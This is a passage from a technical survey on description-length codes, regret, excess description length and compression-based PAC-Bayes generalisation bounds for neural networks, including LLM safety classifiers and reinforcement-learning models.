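All three networks classified every training string correctly. The hand-built solution scores much better on the objective, but training from random weights did not reach it, ending instead with a description of 2.8 million bits. Sending all the labels literally would take only 100,000. With plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, a common training algorithm, the description of the weights was still 2.4 million bits long, and accuracy on the longer strings fell to 49.6%.

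Here the shortest known description belongs to a network that generalises perfectly, whereas in the peptide result the shortest description found belonged to a useless network. This is only one comparison, and the good network came from an algorithm that people already knew to be correct. The theoretical guarantee is also of limited use for a small network and a simple task, because it allows an unspecified constant and applies only to the shortest description, which training may not reach.

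To investigate the failure, Shaw and colleagues trained a much smaller network to copy four binary digits. A hand-built solution had a total description length of 99 bits, while the best result of training from random weights was 337. The prior in the trained network had collapsed into a single broad peak, whereas the hand-built solution used several narrow ones. They suggest looking for training methods that prevent this collapse, or for other asymptotically optimal codes that are easier to minimise.

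## Codes that learn while they transmit

A sender can convey a trained network without describing its weights by sending the training labels to a receiver who has the inputs and knows the training procedure. The receiver can then train the same network. A prequential (short for "predictive sequential") code also uses the network to shorten the message. After each block of labels, both sides train the network on all the labels sent so far, then use it to encode and decode the next block.

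### The protocol

The sender and receiver share the inputs, as before, and agree in advance on the network's architecture, its starting weights, the training procedure and a seed for any random numbers. They then proceed as follows:

1. The sender transmits a first block of labels using a code that gives every class the same probability.
2. Both sides train the network on all the labels sent so far.
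3. The sender encodes the next block with the network's predictions, at the usual −log₂ p bits per label.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until no labels are left, then train once more on the full set.

Both sides now have the same final network. Here is how the message might look for the 1,000 emails:

| Labels | Number trained on | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0 | 1.00 | 50 |
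| 51–100 | 50 | 0.80 | 40 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.60 | 60 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.45 | 90 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.35 | 210 |

The total is 450 bits, compared with 1,000 for sending the labels without compression. The sender encodes each block before the network has trained on it, so a network that memorises old labels without learning to predict new ones saves no bits.

The prediction for each label depends only on the inputs and earlier labels, so multiplying the predictions gives a single probability distribution over all possible columns of labels. This distribution corresponds to a prefix-free code.

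The total code length leaves out the description of the training procedure. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that the length of this description must be added to get an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. It adds little for a standard procedure chosen in advance.

Two other codes turn a whole family of hypotheses into one distribution over label columns. The Bayesian mixture code averages the probabilities that all the hypotheses give to a column, weighted by a prior. The normalised maximum likelihood code divides the highest probability that any hypothesis gives to the column by the sum of these maxima over all possible columns. Suppose the hypotheses are all the possible biases of a coin, and 50 of 1,000 labels are 1s. The best bias in hindsight encodes the labels in 286.4 bits, the mixture with a uniform prior in 292.3, and normalised maximum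 likelihood in 291.7. Normalised maximum likelihood adds 5.3 bits to the best length in hindsight whatever the labels are, while the mixture adds between 4.7 and 10. Neither code is practical for a large network, because the mixture requires an average over every setting of the weights and normalised maximum likelihood requires the best fit to every possible column. If the network can fit every column perfectly, all the maxima are 1, and normalised maximum likelihood is no shorter than sending the labels literally.

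### Compressing image labels

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared several codes on the labels of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. These are the lengths in thousands of bits:

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels sent literally | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
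| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.3 | over 92.8 |
| Variational | 22–24 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The two-part figures count only the weights, so the full messages would be longer. In the random-subspace code, training adjusts 290 numbers for MNIST and 2,900 for CIFAR-10, and a shared random seed determines how they set all the weights. Accuracy with this code reached only 90% on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10.

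The variational code is Hinton and van Camp's method, with a Gaussian distribution for each weight. Blier and Ollivier give two different lengths for this code on MNIST. It compressed the true labels, and about half the message described the network's weights. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the message grew to the length of the uncompressed labels, and the part describing the weights shrank to nothing.

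The prequential code was about half as long as the variational one on CIFAR-10 and less than a fifth as long on MNIST. Its networks also predicted better, with test accuracies of 99.5% on MNIST and 93.3% on CIFAR-10. The best variational code for CIFAR-10 came from a small network with an accuracy below 67%.

Classical theory did not predict such a difference. For regular models with d parameters, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all add about (d/2) log₂ n bits to the entropy of the labels. With a million weights and 50,000 images, this would come to 7.8 million bits, so the formula doesn't describe these networks.

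Blier and Ollivier only conjectured why the variational code did badly. Its length equals that of the Bayesian mixture code plus the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the Gaussian approximation. The KL term may have been large because training failed to find the best Gaussians, or because even the best ones were far from the posterior. The mixture code may also be longer than the prequential code. Blier and Ollivier doubted that the prior was the cause, because changing it made little difference.

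The prequential code has a weakness too, because a large network can predict very badly after training on only a few examples, and the wasted bits stay in the total. In one CIFAR-10 run, the network was already predicting better than equal probabilities would after 1,000 images, but the running total didn't fall below the literal length until about 5,000. Blier and Ollivier reduced this waste by letting the sender choose the best of several models for each block and state the choice, which cut the CIFAR-10 message from 45,300 to 34,600 bits. Choosing among copies of a single network trained for different lengths of time worked almost as well, at 34,900 bits.

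### Regret

The prequential message describes both the labels and the final network. To estimate how much of it belongs to the network, researchers subtract the number of bits the labels would take if the receiver already had that network. The difference is the regret:

regret = prequential length − length of the same labels under the final network.

If the final email network encodes its training labels in 0.30 bits each, or 300 bits in total, the regret is 450 − 300 = 150 bits. On a graph of the loss on each new block, the regret is the area between the curve and the final training loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantity of this kind as a model's description length, so a simple model is one that a network learns from few examples.

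The subtraction is necessary because much of the message may encode randomness in the data. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected prequential length is the entropy of the data plus the total KL divergence between the true probabilities and the network's predictions at each step. If a perfect predictor needed 0.28 bits per email label, 280 of the 450 bits would be unavoidable. A network trained on a million coin tosses would have a prequential description of at least about a million bits, even though there was nothing to learn.

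But regret isn't the length of an actual code for the network, and no receiver can rebuild the weights from 150 bits selected out of the 450. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the subtraction is only a heuristic. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is about the length of the shortest program for the weights and labels together, minus the length of the shortest program for the labels given the weights. However, 450 and 300 are only upper bounds on these two lengths. If the true values were 440 and 250, the weights would need 190 bits, more than the regret. Even with exact lengths, the argument would show only that a short program for the weights exists, and that program might take far longer to run than the original training.

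Regret also depends on how the network learns. If two procedures end at the same weights but one takes more examples to get there, the slower procedure has higher regret.

### The information in the trained weights

Yang, Shi and colleagues, whose measurements of regret appeared at the start, set out to give it a rigorous meaning. They hold the inputs fixed and let the labels Y vary according to their true source, P. Each column of labels leads to some trained weights w. The mutual information I(w; Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing the weights would shorten an ideal description of the labels. Their theorem states that, under a certain condition,

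average regret ≥ I(w; Y) + KL(P‖Q),

where Q is the distribution over label columns that the prequential code defines. The divergence is never negative, so the average regret is at least the information in the weights about the labels.

If training is deterministic, the labels determine the weights, so I(w; Y) equals the entropy of the trained weights. This is their average length under the best possible code, which nobody can write down because it depends on the unknown source of the labels. If training involves random choices, I(w; Y) leaves out the bits that only record those choices, as bits-back coding does.

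The condition compares two probabilities. Let N(Y) be the probability that the final network gives to its training labels, and let T(Y) be the probability that the labels were Y, given that training ended at w. The theorem requires N(Y) ≥ T(Y). The proof then takes one line:

regret = log₂(N/Q) ≥ log₂(T/Q) = log₂(T/P) + log₂(P/Q).

Averaging the last two terms gives the mutual information and the divergence.

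Yang and colleagues call this the interpolation-genericity condition. Interpolation means fitting the training labels almost perfectly, which makes N large. Genericity means that many different label columns lead to the same weights, which makes T small. They expect the condition to fail if the network underfits or memorises the labels so thoroughly that its weights almost identify them.

No one can check the condition directly, because T has no formula for a real network. Estimating it would mean finding which label columns lead to exactly the same weights, and 50,000 images with ten classes have 10^50,000 possible columns. Yang and colleagues instead test a prediction they draw from the theorem, that regret tracks generalisation.

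The condition is also stricter than it looks, because N can be at least as large as T everywhere only if the two are equal. For given weights, both are probability distributions over label columns, so each adds up to 1. If two equally likely columns led to the same weights, for example, the network would have to give each of them a probability of exactly ½. The condition can easily hold for one training run, but the theorem averages over all of them.

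A weaker result needs no condition. The average prequential length is at least the entropy of the labels, and the weights can't contain more information about the labels than that entropy. Hence

average regret ≥ I(w; Y) − average length of the labels under the final network.

If the final network encodes its training labels in 50 bits on average, the average regret can be at most 50 bits less than the information in the weights. The conclusion therefore holds approximately for networks that interpolate. For those networks, however, the regret is nearly the full length of the prequential message and can be much larger than the information in the weights.

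### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the test loss instead of the training loss. For n training labels,

excess description length = prequential length − n × test loss.

If the final email network needs 0.33 bits per label on new emails, its excess description length is 450 − 330 = 120 bits, compared with a regret of 150 bits. The two measures differ by n times the gap between test loss and training loss, here 1,000 × 0.03 = 30 bits.

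Suppose both sides then kept training until the network had memorised all 1,000 labels, and its test loss rose to 0.5 bits. The prequential length would still be 450 bits, because it depends only on predictions made before the network was trained on each label. The regret would rise to 450 bits, while the excess description length would fall to −50 bits. Regret counts everything the network retains about its training labels, whereas excess description length counts only what helps it predict new ones. However, calculating excess description length requires test data, so it can't be used to predict test performance from the training set alone.

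Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected value is not negative if no training step raises the expected loss on new data (the population loss). Each training label is new to the network when the sender encodes it, so its expected code length is the current network's population loss. If the condition holds, the final network's population loss is on average no higher than that of any earlier network, so each label adds zero or more to the expected value. The condition can fail if the learning rate is too high or training continues after the network has started to overfit.

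They use several toy cases to show how the measure behaves.

If the labels are random coin tosses, a network that keeps predicting 50% needs 1 bit for each training or test label, so the excess description length is zero. This requires the network to stay calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the actual frequencies. A network that memorised 1,000 coin tosses and became overconfident might have a test loss of 3 bits per label, which would give an excess description length of −2,000 bits.

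Suppose a learner considers eight rules equally likely, and each predicts a different one of eight labels for some input. Encoding the correct label takes 3 bits, and seeing it leaves only one possible rule. If that rule is always right, the test loss is zero after this single example.

Donoway and colleagues argue that even a binary label can provide many bits about the rule, which is true when the label is surprising. If only one of the eight rules predicts a 1, seeing a 1 provides 3 bits. Seeing a 0 provides 0.19 bits, and the average is 0.54. A binary label can never provide more than 1 bit on average, although the rule it helps to identify may improve any number of later predictions.

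Learning a rule that saves 1 bit per label on 1% of inputs lowers the average test loss by only 0.01 bits. Excess description length can therefore be low even when the model has improved greatly on a small group of inputs.

Suppose a task has 100 equally common concepts, and seeing one example of a concept saves 1 bit on every later example of it. The excess description length per training example is about 0.09 bits after 20 examples, peaks at 0.30 after 179, and falls back to 0.10 after 1,000. It is small at first because most test inputs involve concepts the network hasn't seen, and it falls later because most new examples are redundant.

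A model that must answer "The answer is 12" has to learn the wording as well as the arithmetic. Learning the wording usually takes only a few examples, but it adds bits that have nothing to do with arithmetic. The paper describes the resulting curve inconsistently. In its general statement, the excess per example falls at first, but in its derivation, the excess rises while the model learns the format. The practical advice is to count only the bits for the answer itself.

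### Elicited and newly taught abilities

Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to study fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task. Fine-tuning may elicit an ability the model already had but didn't show, or it may teach a new one. Test scores before and after fine-tuning can look the same in both cases. The distinction matters for safety evaluations because someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a hidden ability.

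They propose that excess description length differs between the two cases. For an elicited ability, the total should be small compared with the improvement, and the amount per example should fall steadily as the training set grows. For a newly taught ability, the total should be large, and the amount per example should rise at first, as in the case with 100 concepts.

They report finding this pattern in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In one experiment, they first taught a model multiplication in a different notation. The target task then behaved like elicitation and needed 10 to 100 times less information. They also fine-tuned only a small set of parameters in some models. Performance began to suffer at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicited abilities, but only above about 1 bit for taught ones.

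The multiplication experiment is the better evidence because the researchers knew which model already had the skill. Without that knowledge, the signature is ambiguous, because a model that learned an entirely new but simple rule from ten examples would also have a small excess description length, and its excess per example would also fall as more data arrived.

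## Guaranteed bounds for large models through compression

Regret can't serve as L(h) in a proved error bound, because it isn't the length of a code for the network. The simple bound becomes vacuous when the code reaches about 1.44 bits per training example, and a code for a large network is usually longer than that, even after heavy compression. Researchers shorten the code by describing only the difference between the trained model and one that existed before they drew the sample.

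### The procedure

The usual method has six steps:

1. Freeze a base model whose training finished before anyone drew the sample.
2. Train a small update to it on the sample.
3. Quantise the update, so that each number takes one of a few permitted values.
4. Compress the result with lossless software and count the bits.
5. Add the bits that mark where the message ends.
6. Measure the compressed model's error on the sample, and put this error and the total description length into a PAC-Bayes bound.

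The receiver already has everything fixed before the sample, including the base model and the decompression program, so these add no bits. The message must contain everything else the receiver needs. If researchers try several configurations and keep the best, the message must also identify which one they kept, which takes only 10 bits for 1,000 configurations. As before, the bound holds however they trained the model.

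This line of work began with image classifiers. In 2019 Zhou and colleagues used compression to obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Lotfi and colleagues tightened such bounds considerably in 2022.

Language models posed a further problem because the words in a document depend on each other. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues treated each document as one example. A modern language model has hundreds of times more parameters than its training data has documents, so the bound required compressing the model more than a hundredfold. According to Finzi and colleagues, this severely degraded its performance. In a second paper that year, Lotfi's group instead counted individual tokens, which are words and word fragments. This gives far more data points, but the bound covers a narrower kind of generalisation.

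### An 80-bit update to a safety classifier

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies the procedure to language models that classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. These models can already do the task, and the update adapts them to a particular set of safety rules.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a standard way to train a small update. It freezes each large weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin trained matrices. On the largest data set tested, the LoRA updates took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, so the bounds were vacuous even with 300,567 examples.

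TinyLoRA produces much smaller updates. It generates random matrices from a seed to define possible weight changes, and trains only the coefficients that set the size of each change. In the smallest version, each layer has a single coefficient. With 2-bit quantisation, that coefficient is −1, 0 or 1 times a scale, so training can only add, subtract or leave out a fixed change.

The 8-billion-parameter version of the classifier Llama Guard 3 has 32 layers, and its coefficients take 64 bits. If each layer has its own 16-bit scale, the scales add 512 bits, for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues use one scale for all layers, which reduces the total to 80 bits. The Elias delta codeword for the number 80 adds 11 bits, bringing the total to 91 bits, or 63.1 nats.

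Their bound is equivalent to

KL(training error ‖ population error) ≤ (63.1 + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / n.

With 792 examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 6.7 and the right-hand side is 0.088. If the compressed classifier gets 15% of the examples wrong, the largest population error that satisfies the inequality is 33.5%. Here is the same calculation for their four sample sizes, with and without the shared scale:

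| Examples | Limit with a shared scale (91 bits) | Limit with separate scales (592 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 792 | 33.5% | 64.7% |
| 1,344 | 28.7% | 52.8% |
| 28,984 | 17.6% | 21.7% |
| 300,567 | 15.8% | 17.0% |

With 792 examples, saving 501 bits on scales turns a bound worse than a coin toss into a useful one, but with 300,000 examples the saving hardly matters.

The real descriptions are slightly longer than 91 bits because they also include the random seed, a bit that marks whether the file is compressed, and a few bits that identify the chosen configuration. However, the term 2 + √(2n) is only necessary for a bound that covers distributions over models. For a single model, the simpler bound with ln(1/δ) would lower the 33.5% to 32.9%.

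### Results for five classifiers

Lamb and colleagues tested two versions of Llama Guard 3 and three of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on four public benchmarks. The ranges below cover the five models:

| Benchmark | Examples | Proved limit with a shared scale | Test error of the same models | Test error with ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
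| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

The limit is within two percentage points of the test error for every model on BeaverTails, but about twice the test error or more on Egida. The shared scale gave the tightest bound in all 40 comparisons, which covered error rates and Brier scores (the average squared difference between the model's probability and the true label). The size of the base model had little effect on the bound. The largest Qwen3Guard had a lower limit on error than the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard on every benchmark.

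The last column shows that the models with this guarantee made more errors on the test set than ordinary LoRA models, whose bounds were all vacuous. Lamb and colleagues found that most of this difference was already present before quantisation, so it comes mainly from training fewer parameters.

Quantisation can also raise the error on the training sample, by 6.5 percentage points on average when rounding to 2 bits and 0.4 points when rounding to 4. On the two smaller benchmarks, 2 bits still gave better bounds because the shorter description outweighed the added error. On the two larger ones, the longer description at 4 bits added so little to the bound that 4 bits did better.

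### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extend the method to models that learn by trial and error. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The program might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run unit tests on code.

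Chance enters this setting through both the draw of problems and the model's sampling, so the same model can answer the same problem correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Zhu and colleagues separate these two sources with the Gumbel-max trick. The model normally draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each token's score and taking the highest total gives exactly the same distribution. The noise doesn't depend on the model, so an answer becomes a fixed function of the problem, the noise and the update, and the usual argument applies.

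Direct reinforcement learning of a tiny update works poorly, so they use three stages:

1. Train a teacher with an ordinary LoRA update, using reinforcement learning.
2. Train a student with a TinyLoRA update. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's.
3. Quantise the student's update to five permitted values.

The receiver needs only the student, so the teacher adds nothing to the description length, however large its update is. Leaving out the teacher reduced the bound on accuracy by 15% on average.

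The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and the student's update had 3,984 numbers. An adaptive code, which estimates how common each of the five values is as it proceeds, encoded them in 3,342 to 7,903 bits. The updates with the shortest descriptions had the same value, close to zero, for over 80% of their numbers. Stating the five values and how many there are takes another 84 bits.

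Because higher accuracy is better, the bound is a lower limit. Let m be the number of training problems and L the description length in bits. They estimated accuracy from 4,096 of the problems, with 64 answers to each, which gives

population accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√64) √((L ln 2 + 2 ln L + ln(3/δ)) / (2m)) − √(ln(3/δ) / (2 × 4,096)).

The term 2 ln L pays for marking the end of the description, and the last square root allows for measuring accuracy on only part of the training set. With δ = 0.05, the total subtracted is:

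| Task | Training problems | Description length | Total subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

This agrees with the gaps of 6 to 11 percentage points that Zhu and colleagues report. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, so the training improved accuracy on new problems of the same kind. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

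The bound does not show what the model learned. The database task accepts an answer only in a strict format, so part of the improvement there may come from learning the format.

### Why bounds for pre-trained models tighten with scale

The description of a model trained from random weights must cover all its parameters, because there is no earlier model to supply most of the description. The bound is non-vacuous only because the model is trained on so much text. Finzi and colleagues study models trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. At 3 bits per parameter, the description length is 0.15 bits per token, whatever the size of the model.

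Their bound compares losses in nats per token. Let C be the description length in nats divided by the number of tokens, plus a negligible term, and let V be the number of different tokens the model can output. Then, with high probability,

expected loss − training loss ≤ C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap.

Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and the quantisation gap is the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights. The term √(2C) comes from mixing the model's predictions with a uniform guess over all tokens, which keeps the loss bounded in the proof.

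For a typical case with V = 50,000 and 3 bits per parameter, Finzi and colleagues put the right-hand side at about 1.8 nats. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the expected loss is at most about 3.8 nats. A training loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 7. At the limit of 3.8 nats, that probability is about 1 in 45, compared with 1 in 50,000 for a random guess. The bound is therefore far from vacuous, although it allows a loss nearly double the training loss.

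They evaluated the bound at 4 bits per parameter on the Pythia models, leaving out the largest because it did not quantise properly. The bound improved steadily with size. Larger models have lower training loss, their loss varies less between tokens, and rounding harms them less. But the terms C ln V and √(2C), which make up about 1.7 of the 1.8 nats in the example, stay the same at a fixed number of bits per parameter.

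For those terms to shrink, the description must grow more slowly than the model. Finzi and colleagues use regret to estimate the information in the weights and find that this information grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, which would make C fall with scale. For the Pythia models, the estimate was longer than the quantised description, but extrapolation suggests it would become shorter between 20 and 30 billion parameters. However, regret is only a heuristic estimate, so it does not give a rigorous bound.

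Qiu and colleagues replace the heuristic with an actual code, which they call requential coding. The model to be compressed is again a student, and the sender and receiver share its starting weights, its training procedure and a random seed. At each step:

1. The student generates a numbered sequence of possible training batches.
2. The sender uses a teacher, trained on real text, to select one of them in such a way that it amounts to a random draw from the teacher.
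3. The sender transmits only the number of the selected batch.
4. Both sides train the student on that batch.

The receiver does not need the teacher to decode the number. If the KL divergence between the teacher and student on a batch is K bits, the number takes at most K + 2 log₂(1 + K) + 5.21 bits on average. For a divergence of 1,000 bits, that is about 1,025 bits, however random the text is.

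Finding a suitable batch could require about 2^K candidates, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the message's length without producing it. Models trained with the usual ratio of tokens to parameters need roughly 1 bit per parameter. The resulting bounds tighten as the models grow. For models with up to billions of parameters, they are tighter than the bounds from 4-bit quantisation, even assuming that quantisation does no harm.

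The bound of Finzi and colleagues covers only token-level generalisation. It limits the average loss on tokens redrawn from the true source, with the text before each position in the training data kept fixed. It doesn't directly limit the loss on a new document, where the preceding text would also be different. The researchers expect the two losses to be related but don't establish the connection.

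### What the base model contributes

In the fine-tuning results, the description length measures only the update. The 80-bit classifier is built on an extensively trained network with 8 billion parameters, which the bound treats as given. A short update is enough because the base model is already capable.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) takes this further by changing only the instructions to a model. It uses a language model's probability for a prompt as the prompt's prior weight. Given some introductory text about detecting hate speech, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" has a description length of about 25 bits. With 160 examples and a training error of 13.1%, the reported bound on the error is 46.8%, while the test error was 11.2%. (The paper's printed formula would give 61%, but the reported bound is still valid because the relative-entropy bound is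 lower, at 37%.) The bound is loose even for a four-word prompt because there are so few examples.

The base model can also have its own bound, and because it was fixed before the sample, every example can serve as a test example. If an unmodified classifier got 30% of the 792 examples wrong, the bound on its population error would be 34%. A 91-bit update would have to halve the training error to 15% before it gave a slightly better bound.

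The guarantee holds only if the base model is independent of the sample. If the model had already memorised the labels of the 792 examples, then with a 91-bit update and no training errors the formula would give an error limit of 8.4%, even for a classifier that was wrong on half of all new examples. This is the same mistake as designing a code after seeing the data, except that the information about the data is hidden in the base model.

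Lamb and colleagues reply that the base model is allowed to have learned from the same kind of data, as long as it did not learn from the particular sample. They say they know of no evidence that the benchmarks were in its training data, but this is hard to rule out because OpenAI Moderation and BeaverTails were public in 2023, before either family of classifiers was released. Zhu and colleagues also use public collections of problems, and do not discuss whether Qwen3.5 was trained on them. A newly collected sample would remove the doubt.

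### The compressed model is the one with the guarantee

The bound applies only to the model that the receiver rebuilds, not to the teacher, the weights before rounding, or a better model trained with ordinary LoRA. Lamb and colleagues answer that the user can deploy the compressed classifier, so that the guarantee covers the model in use. The same answer works for the students of Zhu and colleagues. It is less satisfactory for the pre-trained models, because nobody would deploy the model that Finzi and colleagues' bound covers. That model is quantised and mixes its predictions with random guesses, which have a weight of about 10% in their example.

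A language model caches intermediate results for earlier tokens. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, point out that storing these results with 4 bits instead of 16 can change the model's output without changing any weight. A description of the weights alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two versions.

Eamaz and Soltanalian therefore define a hypothesis by its loss on every possible input and add up the prior weights of all the implementations that share those losses. In one test, they listed all 512 settings of a three-by-three matrix of binary weights at two levels of precision, giving 1,024 implementations of 10 bits each. Pooling those with the same behaviour reduced one description to 8.4 bits. No one can check every input to a large model, so they need fresh examples to confirm that two implementations that agree on the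 sample also agree elsewhere.

### Comparison with held-out examples

Fresh examples can also be used to bound the error directly, without a description length, and the result is often tighter. The Egida benchmark has 196 test examples besides the 792 used for training. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard with the 80-bit update got 14.3% of them wrong, which limits its population error to 21% with 95% confidence. Its compression bound was 38.2%.

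The direct method also works for models with long descriptions. With ordinary LoRA, the same classifier got 11.2% of the test examples wrong. Its compression bound was vacuous, but the test results give an upper bound of 19% on its error, even after correcting for its selection as the best of six configurations on the same test set.

The case for held-out data is even stronger in reinforcement learning. The smallest training set has 438,908 problems, so setting aside 4,096 would use less than 1% of it. The bound would then be 1.9 points below the measured accuracy, instead of 6 to 11. Zhu and colleagues already subtract more than that, 2.2 points, because they measure training accuracy on a subset that is also 4,096 problems.

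One of Lamb and colleagues' two main replies is that labelled safety data are scarce, and their method can use every example for training. They compared the compression bound with the held-out bound while holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. When they held out very little, the compression bound was tighter, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. The held-out bound became tighter when they held out about 10% on the two small benchmarks and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within three percentage points of each other.

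A further experiment suggests that holding out a tenth of the data need not hurt performance. Using the smaller Llama Guard, the researchers chose one configuration by its compression bound after training on all the data, and another by its error on a held-out tenth after training on the rest. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the test error was 21.7% for the first and 20.9% for the second. Training on every example is therefore an advantage only when a tenth of the data is too much to spare, or too small a sample to give a useful bound.

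Their other reply is that a held-out bound depends only on the number of test examples and the errors on them, so it doesn't show which properties of a model help it generalise. The compression bound varies with description length because its formula contains that length, whether or not description length affects the actual error. In their results, ordinary LoRA had by far the longest descriptions and the lowest test errors.

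Finzi and colleagues mainly aim to explain why large language models generalise. A test set can show that a model has a small generalisation gap, while their bound derives a limit on the gap from measurable properties of the model and its training. They acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete, because the training curve indicates that the model contains relatively little information but doesn't explain why.

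## Whether shorter descriptions predict better results on new data

An error bound can hold for every network in a collection even if the networks with lower bounds generalise worse, so testing whether description length predicts the generalisation gap requires measurements on trained networks.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. They kept the architecture, the training algorithm and its settings the same. These are the results without any technique for preventing overfitting:

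| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. A larger Inception network reached 95% training accuracy on more than a million ImageNet images with random labels from 1,000 classes. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

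A measure that depends only on the architecture, such as the VC dimension or the number of parameters times a fixed number of bits, has the same value for both versions of a network, so it can't explain the difference between their gaps. Weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) don't explain the small gap either, since the Inception network's test accuracy was already 85.8% without them and rose only to 89.1% with both.

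*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the class of rules that the training procedure can output is not simple, even though the procedure generalises well on the true labels. If the class were simple, training error would be close to population error for any labels. Random labels force the population error to be high, so the training error would have to be high too, but it was close to zero.

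A description length that depends on the trained weights can distinguish the two versions. Because there are few short codewords, a network that perfectly fits random labels for all 50,000 images almost certainly needs a description about as long as the labels, or 166,000 bits. That is 3.3 bits per image, well above the 1.44 at which the simple bound becomes vacuous. A network trained on the true labels may have a much shorter description, but this is not guaranteed.

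Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that PAC-Bayes bounds and bounds for countable sets of hypotheses can therefore account for these results. Wilson recommends a flexible set of hypotheses with a soft preference for simpler ones that fit the data. The description-length prior has this form, since it excludes no hypothesis that has a codeword. The preference may or may not also help to predict which of two networks will generalise better.

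### Comparing many measures at once

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 complexity measures, which are quantities that should be lower when the generalisation gap is smaller. They chose three values for each of seven training settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. Repetitions and a second data set brought the total to over 10,000 networks. They stopped training every network at the same low training loss, because differences in that loss could otherwise predict the gap.

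They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is the fraction of network pairs that the measure and the gap rank in the same order, minus the fraction they rank in the opposite order. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

A measure can score well just by tracking a single setting, such as network depth. In this collection, a measure that captured only depth, and guessed at random between networks of equal depth, would have a τ of 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated τ among networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this average.

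| Measure | Overall τ | Controlled τ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes, based on random changes to the weights | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| The true gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral bound multiplies together the largest factors by which the layers can stretch their inputs. The path norm combines the weights along every route from input to output. Sharpness depends on the size of the smallest change to the weights that can raise the training error to 10%.

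These results give mixed support to description length as a predictor. Under a fixed-length code, description length is proportional to the number of parameters, and networks with more parameters tended to have smaller gaps, so longer descriptions went with better generalisation. The sharpness and PAC-Bayes measures, which are closer to codes that record each weight only as precisely as necessary, correlated positively with the gap. But the best measure in the table, with a τ of 0.48, still ranks about 26% of pairs in the wrong order.

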